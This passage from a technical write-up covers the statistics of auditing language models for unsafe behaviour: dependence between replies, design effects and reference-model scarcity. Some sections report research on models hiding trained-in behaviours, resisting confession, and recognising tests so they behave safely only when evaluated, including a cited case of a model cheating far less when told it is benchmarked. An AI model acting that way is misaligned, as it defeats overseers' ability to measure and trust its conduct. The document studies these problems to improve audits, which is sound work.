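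Shihab and colleagues suspect that the formula failed because of the normal approximation, which is poor for such small audits, and a permutation test that is stricter than its nominal 5%. They did not measure the two effects separately. Unrepresentative calibration data did not cause the failure. In an earlier trial of the same kind, efficacy differed by at most 35% between the calibration and audit texts, and the formula fell short even where the two values nearly agreed.

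Another likely cause is that the formula leaves out the extra variation in a mixed set. For GPT-Neo 125M on Wikipedia texts, e was 3.15 and the formula gave a sample size of 17 texts. A fifth of the scores in the mixed set come from a distribution centred more than three standard deviations above the rest. If seen and unseen texts have equally variable scores, this raises the standard deviation of the mixed scores by about 60% and lowers the expected detection rate from 80% to 71%. The measured rate was 61%. The simulated test, which includes this variation automatically, gave a sample size of 48 texts and had a detection rate of 90%.

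These audits were too small for a modest b to matter much. In an audit of thousands of replies, the normal approximation is usually better, but b matters far more. Simulating from calibration data cannot reveal an error that appears only in the audited model.

Shihab and colleagues also derived a lower limit on ε that holds for any distribution of scores. With 512 texts, the limit never rose above zero. Certifying a share of 10% to 20% would take about 3,500 to 79,000 texts in each group, so a limit of zero from an ordinary audit is very weak evidence that ε is low.

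### Harmless differences in wording

With enough replies, a test of "no difference" rejects even when the difference is real but unimportant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked the same about "R.A. Fisher". The model answered yes 87.0% of the time without the full stops and 94.8% with them. With 168,700 replies to each wording, the p-value was practically zero. At α = 1%, only about 400 replies to each wording are needed to reject "no difference" 90% of the time.

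The test is correct that the two rates differ. But the difference comes from punctuation, so an auditor would be wrong to treat it as a sign of danger. The null hypothesis has to allow for harmless variation, because neither a better classifier nor more data would fix the problem.

To do this, Acharyya and colleagues wrote 72 versions of the question that a user would consider equivalent, adding titles such as "Professor" or changing "was a" to "worked as a". Their test estimates the share of yes answers for each of a random selection of these versions and for the new question. It rejects only if the new question's share differs from every version's share by more than a tolerance. In one run with a budget of five million replies, the test used 26 versions and a tolerance of 8.5 percentage points.

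The full stops then rarely caused a rejection, but calling Fisher a eugenicist did. Calling him a geneticist, which is closer to the original, also caused a rejection when the budget was large. However, the guarantee required at least two million replies, even for α = 10%. It also assumes that the shares for equivalent questions are spread evenly over a range, but the shares for the 72 versions were not.

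An auditor can apply the same idea to the summed score. If harmless differences can raise a safe model's average score by up to δ, the threshold for the sum over n replies has to rise by nδ. With δ = 0.02, this allowance is 8 after 400 replies and 200 after 10,000, the same as the errors in the first table.

The allowance limits what the sum can detect. If unsafe replies score 2 higher than safe ones on average and δ is 0.02, the sum cannot reliably detect an unsafe share below 1%, however many queries the auditor sends. A count of extreme replies may still detect a share that small.

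## Why replies from the same model can be dependent

If an auditor opens a new session for every query and draws the queries at random from a large pool, the replies of one particular model are close to IID. Methods that assume independence are then sound for questions about that model alone. For example, if none of 30 replies is unsafe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the model's share of unsafe replies is 9.5%, regardless of how other models behave.

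The likelihood ratio, however, compares two classes, safe models and unsafe models. All the replies in an audit come from one model, and models within a class differ. Suppose half of all unsafe models give an unsafe reply 1% of the time and the other half do so 19% of the time. The first reply from a randomly chosen unsafe model is unsafe with probability 10%. If it is unsafe, the model is probably from the 19% group, and the probability that the second reply is unsafe rises to about 18%. The first reply is evidence about the second because both come from the same unknown model, even though the first does not influence the second.

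Statisticians call such replies conditionally independent. They are independent given the model, but not given only the class "unsafe model".

### Exchangeability

A sequence of replies is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same probability. IID replies are always exchangeable. The replies in the example are also exchangeable, because an unsafe reply is as likely to come first as last.

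Bruno de Finetti's theorem, which dates from the 1930s, connects exchangeability with independence. If an exchangeable sequence could continue forever, its probabilities have the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = average over θ of Pθ(x₁) · Pθ(x₂) · … · Pθ(xₙ),

for every n and some fixed distribution of θ. Here θ stands for whatever the replies have in common, such as the model's weights, its settings and any hidden instructions. An auditor who believes that the order of the replies carries no information can therefore always treat them as IID draws from an unknown source.

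The theorem requires an infinite sequence. If an auditor shuffles a benchmark that contains exactly one trick question, the replies are exchangeable, but the trick question can come up only once. No average of IID sources can guarantee this. With a large pool of prompts, the difference from such an average is negligible.

### The likelihood ratio for a class of models

Let w₁(θ) be the share of unsafe models that are of kind θ, and w₀(θ) the share of safe models that are. For a known model, the probability of the list of replies is a product. An auditor who knows only the class has to average that product over the class, so the ratio in the Neyman-Pearson lemma becomes

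Λ(x₁, …, xₙ) = [sum over θ of w₁(θ) · Pθ(x₁) · … · Pθ(xₙ)] / [sum over θ of w₀(θ) · Pθ(x₁) · … · Pθ(xₙ)].

This is a product of single-reply ratios only if each class contains just one kind of model. The earlier formula for models that flatter or belittle their users covers two kinds of unsafe model and one kind of safe model.

A single-reply classifier trained on the pooled replies of many models gives outputs that are already averaged over those models. Multiplying these outputs would be correct if a different, randomly chosen model had written each reply.

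Multiplying single-reply ratios can greatly overstate the evidence. In the example with unsafe shares of 1% and 19%, suppose also that safe models never give an unsafe reply. The probability of 30 replies with none unsafe is 0.99³⁰ = 0.740 for the milder kind of unsafe model and 0.81³⁰ = 0.002 for the worse kind. The average is 0.371, so a clean run divides the odds of "unsafe" by 2.7. Multiplying single-reply ratios gives 0.9³⁰ = 0.042, which would divide the odds by 24. The correct factor is much smaller because a clean run is weak evidence against the milder kind, even though it almost excludes the worse kind.

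Training on single replies can still supply the parts of the correct ratio, as long as they are multiplied across replies before being averaged over the unknown parameter. Nachman and Thaler used this method to estimate such a parameter. In one test, each set of 100 numbers came from a normal distribution with a mean between −0.5 and 0.5. They trained a network that took one number and one proposed mean and returned the likelihood ratio for that mean. For each set, they multiplied the 100 ratios at each of 20 proposed means, then averaged over the means. The estimates were about as accurate as those of a network that took all 100 numbers at once.

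For the mass of the top quark, the same method gave results that agreed closely with a set network's, but the estimates were noticeably biased. Nachman and Thaler attribute the bias partly to having only about 40 collisions per set. They also had far more varied training data than an auditor would, because they drew 10,000 different means. An auditor would need thousands of models to match that variety.

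### A limit that more queries cannot raise

Suppose each model's reply scores vary around that model's own average with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that these averages are normally distributed, with a mean of +0.2 for unsafe models and −0.2 for safe models, and a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group.

Let x̄ be the mean score of n replies. Across the models of one class, x̄ has variance 0.04 + 1/n, where the first part comes from differences between models and the second from chance variation between replies. The separation is

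d = 0.4 / √(0.04 + 1/n).

With 30 replies this is 1.48. If all the models in a class were identical, it would be 0.4 × √30 = 2.19.

| Replies | Separation, identical models | Separation, varying models | AUC, varying models | Detection rate at α = 1%, varying models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 10% |
| 30 | 2.19 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 20% |
| 100 | 4.00 | 1.79 | 0.90 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 12.65 | 1.98 | 0.92 | 36% |
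| No limit | No limit | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |

More queries reduce only the second part of the variance. With more than 25 replies, that part is the smaller of the two, and the separation never exceeds 0.4/0.2 = 2. An auditor with unlimited queries would learn the model's average exactly, but that average is above zero for 16% of safe models and below zero for 16% of unsafe ones.

The correct log-likelihood ratio in this example is

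log Λ = 0.4 · n · x̄ / (1 + 0.04n).

The numerator is the summed score for identical models, and the denominator reduces it to account for variation between models. For 1,000 replies averaging 0.2, the summed score is 80, which would put "unsafe" beyond any reasonable doubt. The correct value is 1.95, which multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 7.

The denominator is the same for every model that answers n queries, so leaving it out does not change the ranking or the AUC. Leaving it out does change the false alarm rate if the auditor calculates the threshold from reply noise alone. A threshold meant to flag 1% of safe models flags 5.8% of them with 30 replies and 36% with 1,000. Score bias has a similar effect, but here the shift differs from model to model, so no single correction removes it. Setting the threshold from whole audits of known safe models gives the correct false alarm rate, but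 the limit of 2 remains.

The limit applies because the auditor is using the score as an indirect sign of class membership, as when looking for faint traces of a hidden intention in ordinary answers. It does not apply if the auditor instead defines an unsafe model as one whose own rate of harmful replies exceeds, say, one in a thousand. With enough independent replies and an accurate judge, the auditor can then determine whether a model is unsafe, whatever the rates of other models, unless its rate is exactly one in a thousand.

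### Too few reference models

Adding reference models reduces the standard error much more than adding queries to the same models. In the example, 1,000 replies from each of five reference models give an estimate of their class average with a standard error of 0.091. Unlimited replies from those five models would reduce it only to 0.089. Using fifty models with 30 replies each reduces it to 0.038, with less than a third as many replies in total.

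A varied collection of reference models also lets the auditor look for a score that differs between the classes but varies little within each one. If such a score kept the gap of 0.4 and halved the variation between models to 0.1, the limit on the separation would double to 4 and the limit on the AUC would rise to 0.998.

Few unsafe reference models exist. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 language models with hidden behaviours such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They note that earlier work had supplied only a handful. All 56 are modified versions of one open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and combine 14 behaviours with four training recipes, so they are less varied than 56 separately developed models would be. (They also released versions built on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B.) The benchmark has no matching collection of safe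 models, so an auditor would have to make one, preferably by giving the same base model equally heavy training on harmless material.

Unsafe models can differ widely in how easily an audit identifies their hidden behaviour. An investigating AI agent with ordinary chat access made 16 attempts per model and succeeded in 35.5% of runs. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the 64 runs on the four models with any one behaviour would have given about 23 successes, with a standard deviation of 4. The agent succeeded in 60 of 64 runs on the models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, and in 17 of 64 on the models that defer to users. More runs per model would measure these rates more precisely but would add little information about a fifteenth behaviour.

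How the audited model was trained also affects how well an audit works. In the most successful set-up, the agent used a tool in which a second AI model wrote varied openings for the audited model to continue. The agent identified the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it, but in only 58% of runs overall. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. An auditor whose reference models had all learned from documents would have greatly overestimated how often the method succeeds.

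With so few models, even the correct formula can mislead. Suppose the auditor fills in the two averages with the reference models themselves. In the normal example, take an audited model whose replies average 0.05, and suppose the closest unsafe reference model is 0.02 away and the closest safe one is 0.05 away. With many replies these two dominate their averages, and the log of the ratio is about

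(n/2) · (0.05² − 0.02²) = 0.00105n,

assuming equal numbers of reference models in each class. After 10,000 replies the estimated odds of "unsafe" have grown by a factor of more than 30,000, only because an unsafe reference model happened to be slightly closer. The correct factor is about 1.6. It is safer to fit a smooth distribution to the reference models' averages, as the normal formula does, although the auditor then has to trust the shape of that distribution.

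### Splitting the data by model

If an auditor splits labelled replies at random into training and test data, both sets will usually contain replies from the same models. A classifier can then score well on the test by identifying which model wrote each reply. Parikh showed that forty one-word answers were usually enough to identify one model among 94.

For example, suppose each reply has 100 measurable features unrelated to safety. In each feature, the models' averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each model's replies vary around its average with a standard deviation of 1, all independently. The auditor has ten safe and ten unsafe reference models. By chance alone, the averages of the two groups differ by about 0.2 × √(2/10) = 0.09 in each feature, which adds up to a distance of 0.89 over 100 features. A linear classifier that has learned the direction between the two group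 averages reaches an AUC of about 0.73 on new single replies from the same twenty models, and 0.99 when it averages 30 replies. On new models its AUC is 0.5, because that direction is unrelated to safety.

All of a model's replies therefore have to go into the same part of the data. Often, related models should be kept together too, because the four *AuditBench* models with the same behaviour may share training material. A real unsafe model may also have a behaviour that none of the reference models has. The auditor can simulate this case by leaving out each behaviour in turn, training on the other 13 and testing on the one left out. Leaving out a training recipe or a base model instead tests for other kinds of novelty.

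Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 models with six of the 14 behaviours. Their overall results cover all 14, including those six, so the results may slightly overstate how well the tools would work on a behaviour that nobody has seen before.

### When a set classifier gains

In the example with normal scores, a set classifier and the summed score rank models of the same audit length identically, since both rank them by x̄. The set classifier can do better than the summed score when the replies contain information about what the model's replies have in common.

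Suppose a model's style raises its danger scores, and the variation of 0.2 between models comes entirely from style. A second score measures style alone, with the same reply noise of 1. The style score barely helps a classifier that uses one reply, because a single style score is nearly all noise. Its best weight is −0.04 for each unit of weight on the danger score. Over many replies, the average style score closely estimates the model's style, and subtracting it removes the variation between models. The best weight is −0.55 with 30 replies and −0.98 with 1,000.

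| Replies | AUC, summed single-reply classifier | AUC, best set classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | above 0.9999 |

The set classifier exceeds the old limit of 0.92 because it uses the style score, which measures the shared cause. Without that score, no set classifier could exceed the limit.

Nachman and Thaler propose a training procedure for data that are only approximately independent. The user first trains a classifier on single items, then combines its outputs by the product rule, and finally trains the combined network further on whole sets so that it learns how the items depend on one another. They intended the procedure for the particles within a jet and did not test it.

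This method suits audits because the first stage can learn from every labelled reply, and there may be hundreds of thousands. The last stage only has to learn corrections. In the style example, it would start from a nearly correct classifier and change one weight. But the last stage has only as many independent examples as there are reference models. With a few dozen models, it should probably adjust only a handful of parameters, and the auditor should stop training when performance on left-out models no longer improves.

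### Hidden prompts and service settings

An auditor who queries a model through a company's service does not control everything the replies have in common. For example, the company may place its own system prompt before every query, which shifts all the replies together.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured how much added system prompts disturb tests of whether a service runs the model it advertises. Model Equality Testing compares the text of the service's replies with reference replies. The rank-based uniformity test checks whether the service's replies have uniformly distributed ranks among the reference model's own replies. Both tests had a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. Without added prompts, they wrongly rejected 0 and 2 of 36 genuine models, respectively. When Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five genuine models, the tests rejected them 67% and 53%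 of the time. These rates are rough because they may come from only 15 trials per test. Together with the 7% for a third test, they would fit 10, 8 and 1 rejections in 15 trials.

Whether such rejections are errors depends on what the test is meant to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which introduced the second test, counts an added prompt among the deviations the test should detect. The prompt changes the distribution of replies, so collecting more replies would only make the rejection more certain. But the rejections are wrong if taken as evidence that the company has substituted another model. A safety auditor also has to decide whether the hidden prompt is part of the system under audit. It is if users also receive it, but a threshold set using models without the prompt may be wrong.

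The third test, Wang and colleagues' own, offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and records which one the model picks. They reason that a system prompt changes the wording of replies much more than it changes the choice of tool. With 50 requests in each of 20 situations, the test told the two models apart in all 630 pairs. As in the normal example, the remedy is to use a score that a shared cause hardly affects but that still differs between the groups.

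Services charge for the text a model reads, so a bill can reveal a hidden prompt. When Parikh sent a one-line request for the date, the bill showed 12 input tokens for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. The surplus was the same for every message and came mostly from stored text, so the same long passage evidently preceded every query. A normal bill does not prove that nothing was added. Four GPT-5 models were billed for only 11 tokens but gave the correct date, which must have reached them in some other way.

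An auditor can also send a system prompt and see what changes. When Parikh did this at one company's service for the model Kimi K2.5, the surplus fell from 19 tokens to one, which suggests that Parikh's prompt replaced the company's default. The surplus remained at two other services.

Services also run the same model with different settings. Of 15 services that offered DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 had the model reason before answering on at least 99% of calls, three never did and one did on 38%. Replies from that last service could still be independent if it decided at random for each call, but if the decision depended on the time of day, replies from the same hour would be alike. Spreading the queries over different days and services turns part of the shared variation into differences between replies, which the auditor can measure and average out.

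### Memory between sessions

Replies remain exchangeable under a fixed hidden prompt, but not when the assistant has memory. If it stores notes about its users, an early query can affect hundreds of later replies, so the order of the queries matters. De Finetti's theorem then no longer applies, and averaging over possible models does not correct the likelihood ratio.

New sessions may not prevent this. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* considers a dishonest company that sends some queries to a different model, choosing them partly based on the customer's past queries. Such a company could serve the genuine model to any account that appears to be running a test. Kaur therefore requires an independent repetition of an audit to start from scratch, with a different operator or random seed and no shared state.

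The auditor can check for memory by sending the queries in random order and comparing early replies with late ones, or each reply with the next. Shuffling the recorded replies many times shows how large such differences would be by chance if the replies were exchangeable. This check cannot detect a cause that affects all the replies equally, because the replies then look exactly like IID draws.

### Models that recognise a test

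A model that recognises an audit may behave differently throughout it. Let t be the probability that an unsafe model recognises the audit as a whole and then replies exactly as a safe model would. If Λ′ is the likelihood ratio for a model that never recognises an audit, the correct ratio is

Λ = t + (1 − t) · Λ′.

Λ is at least t whatever the replies are, so a clean audit can divide the odds of "unsafe" by at most 1/t. The detection rate is at most 1 − t + tα. Kaur generalises the argument by showing that if a model adopts a single policy when it infers that it is being tested, its replies together can carry no more information about its safety than that policy does.

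An audit is weakened much less if the model recognises individual sessions independently than if it recognises the whole audit. If an unsafe model recognises a random share t of the sessions and behaves well in those, its unsafe share falls from ε to (1 − t)ε. The auditor then needs about 1/(1 − t) times as many queries to see one unsafe reply, or 1.75 times as many when t = 43%. With enough queries, a clean run can still lower the odds that the model is unsafe by any factor. If the model instead had a 43% chance of recognising the whole audit, no clean run could divide those odds by more than 2.3.

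*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the 43% figure from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator examined the model's internal activity in each audit transcript, and a judge scored the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. In 43% of transcripts the score was at least 6, which meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The shares for Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. These shares do not estimate t, because the choice may not have hidden any misbehaviour. cheema mainly objects that the card does not give the direction or size of the effect on behaviour.

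In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, but this had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, many with tools running on isolated computers that imitate real ones. The card lists flaws in this imitation among the audit's blind spots, because they can reveal to the model that it is being tested. A flaw shared by all these computers could affect every session that uses them, so the sessions might provide far less independent evidence than their number suggests.

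A small experiment suggests that the effect on behaviour can now be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the experiment told the model about the test rather than leaving the model to recognise it. If the two rates for Fable 5.2 are right, an auditor would need 8 independent runs without the line for a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once, and 42 runs with the line.

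## Repeated samples and related prompts

Replies can also be alike because the queries are related. If an auditor samples ten replies to one prompt, or sends ten paraphrases of it, the replies share whatever makes that prompt easy or hard to answer safely. This happens even in an audit of a single known model, so it is in addition to any effect of variation between models.

### The design effect

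Suppose an audit has k groups of m replies, or n = km in all. A group might be the replies to one prompt, or to all the prompts built from one template. Each score has variance σ², scores from different groups are unrelated, and two scores from the same group have correlation ρ. This ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, not the square root of the chi-square distance that ρ stood for in the section on rare replies. It equals the share of the variance that lies between groups:

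ρ = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups).

The total of one group's scores has variance mσ² from the single scores, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. The average of all n scores therefore has variance

(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Independent scores would give the same variance if there were only

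effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

of them. If the groups differ in size, the average size is a reasonable substitute for m.

In the earlier example with normal scores, an audit needed 542 independent replies to keep both error rates at 1%. With ten replies per prompt and ρ = 0.171, the design effect is 2.54, so the audit needs about 1,380 replies from 138 prompts.

However large m is, one group is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent replies, which is fewer than six at ρ = 0.171. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) states this as a feasibility limit: if ρ is 1/n₀ or more, no number of judgments from a single group can reach an effective sample size of n₀.

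### Measured correlations

The value of 0.171 comes from *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. Eight versions of Google's Gemini answered 350 prompts under three sets of system instructions, giving 8,830 replies, which Keough's tests treated as independent. With about 25 replies per prompt, the design effect is 5.15. The replies therefore carry about as much information as 1,716 independent ones, and Keough's confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide.

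*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports a far higher correlation. The researchers asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that nobody can look up or count exactly, and measured each error in powers of ten. When the same model answered the same question twice, the two errors had a correlation of 0.906, so thirty answers were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%.

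The table adds three cases. *Who Gets Named* (2026) studies when language models name individual people in their answers. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions built from each underlying rule. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) asked language models to rate the same items ten times.

| Source | What a group shares | ρ | Nominal number | Effective number |
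|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keough | Prompt | 0.171 | 8,830 | 1,716 |
| *Who Gets Named* | Prompt | 0.258 | 2,400 | 407 |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | Rule | about 0.90 | about 5,200 | 127–133 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Question | 0.906 | 30 | 1.10 |
| *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* | Rated item | 0.50–0.93 | 10 | 1.07–1.81 |

The last row concerns the judge, not the audited model. Asking one judge to rate a reply again adds little, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Even for the judge model whose ratings are least correlated, going from ten ratings to twenty raises the effective number of independent ratings only from 1.81 to 1.89. Keough had four judge models score the same 1,200 replies and found that differences between judges caused about half of the noise in the votes. A majority vote among three ratings by one judge cannot reduce that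 half of the noise.

The effect of clustering can also be negligible. In data from Arena, a site where people compare models on prompts of their own, few prompts occur more than once. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that allowing for correlation within prompts left the standard errors in these data practically unchanged.

### Why an auditor cannot borrow someone else's ρ

The correlation ρ depends on which prompts are in the collection. The true answers in Fortuna and Bertalanič's main benchmark range from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and a model's average error varies enormously between questions. On 15 questions about counting objects in containers, with answers between 13 and 382, the correlation was 0.733, though this is a rough figure because there were so few questions. If an auditor mixes harmless prompts with dangerous ones, ρ will be higher than for a collection of equally dangerous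 prompts, even if the model's replies to each prompt vary just as much in both collections.

The correlation ρ also depends on what else varies within a group. Keough's value of 0.171 comes from pooled replies by different models under different instructions. The instructions alone account for about a fifth of the variance in the scores, and all of that variance is within prompts, so it lowers ρ. Repeated replies from one model under one instruction would probably have a higher correlation.

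The quantity the auditor wants to estimate matters even more. After Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on each question in each run, the remaining errors of two answers had a correlation between −0.010 and +0.032. Thirty answers to one question therefore give about as much information as thirty independent answers about how the model answers that question, but barely more than a single answer about how it does on questions in general. An auditor who cares only about a fixed list of prompts needs no correction for the choice of prompts, but most auditors want to generalise beyond their list.

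If the auditor sends the same prompts to the audited model and to reference models, the prompts' shared effects largely cancel out in the comparison. *Who Gets Named* points out that a design-effect correction would then adjust the standard error in the wrong direction. Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*. Accounting for the shared questions reduced the standard error of a difference between two models from 0.0157 to 0.0130, a reduction that would otherwise require 46% more questions.

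### Templates, paraphrases and a single author

Grouping replies by prompt is not enough if the prompts are related. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every reply to any of them as one group. In one measurement, 670 judged replies came from only 52 groups. For *DiagnosticIQ*, grouping the questions by rule widened the 95% interval on a model's accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points. Three leading models scored within one point of each other, so the benchmark could not separate them.

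Keough wrote ten sample prompts for each of seven categories and had Claude 4.5 Opus write the rest. Prompts modelled on the same samples may be alike in ways that a correlation measured by prompt does not capture, so even 1,716 may be too high.

An automated auditor that writes every scenario is a more extreme case. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a situation and plays the user and the environment, and a judge scores the audited model's behaviour. They varied only the background material given to the auditor, with about 20 runs per condition. For one pair of auditor and audited model, the average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale when the auditor could read transcripts of the audited model on a related benchmark. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that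 increase. For another pair, giving the auditor a real codebase lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3.

All the runs in one condition share the auditor's instructions, so in this respect they form a single group. More runs give a more precise average for that set-up, but they cannot show how much the average would change under another set-up. Using the same auditor on known safe models removes only some of this problem, because the effect of the background material differed between pairs of models. A safer audit would compare results across several auditor models and several sets of instructions.

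### Rates per prompt and rates per reply

Repeated samples can make a result ambiguous, as in the Claude 2 result mentioned earlier. Four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%, produced a bad reply. But Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and Kaur notes that nobody can work out the rate per reply from the published numbers. If one bad reply was enough to count a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 bad replies, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. Anthropic also reported that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its replies, which suggests that bad replies cluster strongly by prompt.

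The rate of unsafe behaviour per prompt can differ widely from the rate per reply. Suppose model A always gives an unsafe reply to 1% of prompts and never to the others, while model B has a 1% chance of giving an unsafe reply to any prompt. Both have a rate of 1% per reply. With five samples per prompt, the auditor finds at least one unsafe reply for 1% of A's prompts and 4.9% of B's. With fifty samples, the figures are 1% and 39%. A rate per prompt therefore means little without the number of samples. The rate per reply is closer to what users experience, since they usually get one reply to each prompt.

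### Clustering and the chance of seeing nothing

Replacing n in the clean-run formula, (1 − ε)ⁿ, with the effective sample size can give the wrong probability of seeing no hit, because the effective sample size is defined to match the variance of an average. Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model instead.

In this model, each prompt has its own probability p of producing an unsafe reply, and replies to the same prompt are independent given p. Across prompts, p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters

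a = ε(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

The average of p is then ε, and two replies to the same prompt have correlation ρ. The probability that m replies to one prompt include no unsafe one is

[b/(a + b)] · [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] · … · [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)],

and for k unrelated prompts the auditor raises this to the power k. The next table applies the formula to 30 prompts with ten replies each. The middle columns assume ε = 1%, and the last gives the 95% upper limit on ε after a clean run.

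| ρ | Chance of no hit, beta-binomial | Chance of no hit, effective sample size | Upper limit after no hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 58% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 74% | 74% | 9.5% |

The shortcut is right only at the two extremes. At ρ = 0.1 it gives 20% where the model gives 12%.

Clustering makes a run with no unsafe replies more likely, whatever the distribution of p. The probability of m safe replies to a prompt, (1 − p)ᵐ, is convex in p, so its average across prompts with different p is higher than its value at the average p. When p varies this way, unsafe replies tend to come from a few prompts, which the auditor may not have included.

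The size of the increase depends on more than ρ. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always gets an unsafe reply and the rest get one 0.9% of the time. Here too ε is about 1% and ρ about 0.1, but the chance of a clean run is only 6%. The beta-binomial is an assumption about how risk varies between prompts, and a clean run cannot test it. The auditor also cannot estimate ρ from a clean run, because it has no unsafe replies that could show clustering. The auditor can estimate ρ on models known to misbehave, or report the upper limit for several values of ρ, as in the table.

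Correlation between replies to the same prompt also changes how unsafe replies combine into a likelihood ratio. Suppose unsafe models give unsafe replies 1% of the time and safe models 0.1%, with ρ = 0.1 for both. The first unsafe reply multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 10. The probability that the next reply to the same prompt is also unsafe is then ε + ρ(1 − ε), which is 10.9% for an unsafe model and 10.1% for a safe one. A second unsafe reply to that prompt therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.08, whereas one to an unrelated prompt would multiply them by 10 again. A summed score that gives both replies to the same prompt equal weight would overstate the combined likelihood ratio by a factor of about nine.

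Correlation between replies to the same prompt also increases false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of a safe model's replies, and the test raises an alarm at 19 or more flags in 1,000 replies. The false alarm rate is 0.7% if the wrong flags are independent, but about 4% if there are ten replies per prompt and the wrong flags have a correlation of 0.1 within prompts. A threshold set from whole audits of safe models, with the same prompts and number of samples, accounts for this automatically.

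### Intervals that are too narrow

Most published error bars are based on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating an average as approximately normal. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this approximation on 80,000 simulated evaluations with between 3 and 100 questions. Intervals meant to contain the true success rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer.

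Bowyer and colleagues simulated models with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Rare behaviour is a harder case because the usual interval has zero width when there are no hits. With ε = 1% and 100 independent replies, there are no hits 37% of the time, so the interval can contain the true rate at most 63% of the time. This maximum falls to about 50% if the 100 replies come from ten prompts sampled ten times each, with ρ = 0.1. For independent replies, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which remain valid in small samples.

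They also simulated grouped questions. The standard correction, clustered standard errors, adds up the deviations from the overall average within each group before squaring them:

standard error² = (1/n²) · sum over groups of (total deviation in the group)².

Positive correlation makes the deviations in a group add up, which raises the result. But the correction needs many groups, and in small evaluations its intervals were too narrow. Its result is also zero when there are no hits. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every size. That comparison favoured the Bayesian method, since Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the model it assumes. When they generated data from other distributions, the Bayesian method generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

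### Choosing a remedy

Sending each prompt once is the simplest remedy and gives the most information per reply about the average. But auditors then can't measure how much replies to the same prompt vary, and this approach doesn't correct for prompts that share a template.

An auditor who already has repeated samples can average them by prompt and treat the averages as the data. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, does this with 225 short scenarios that each model answered 30 times. The repeats were nearly identical at a temperature of zero, so treating each model's 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Averaging also gives every prompt equal weight. Keough's published averages instead count 87 combinations of prompt, model and instruction five times each, because the data include repeated runs.

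Averaging the scores dilutes rare unsafe replies, because a blatant reply may be averaged with nine ordinary ones. The auditor can instead count the prompts with at least one blatant reply. If the prompts are unrelated and every model gets the same number of samples per prompt, this is a count of independent units, so the exact binomial formulas apply.

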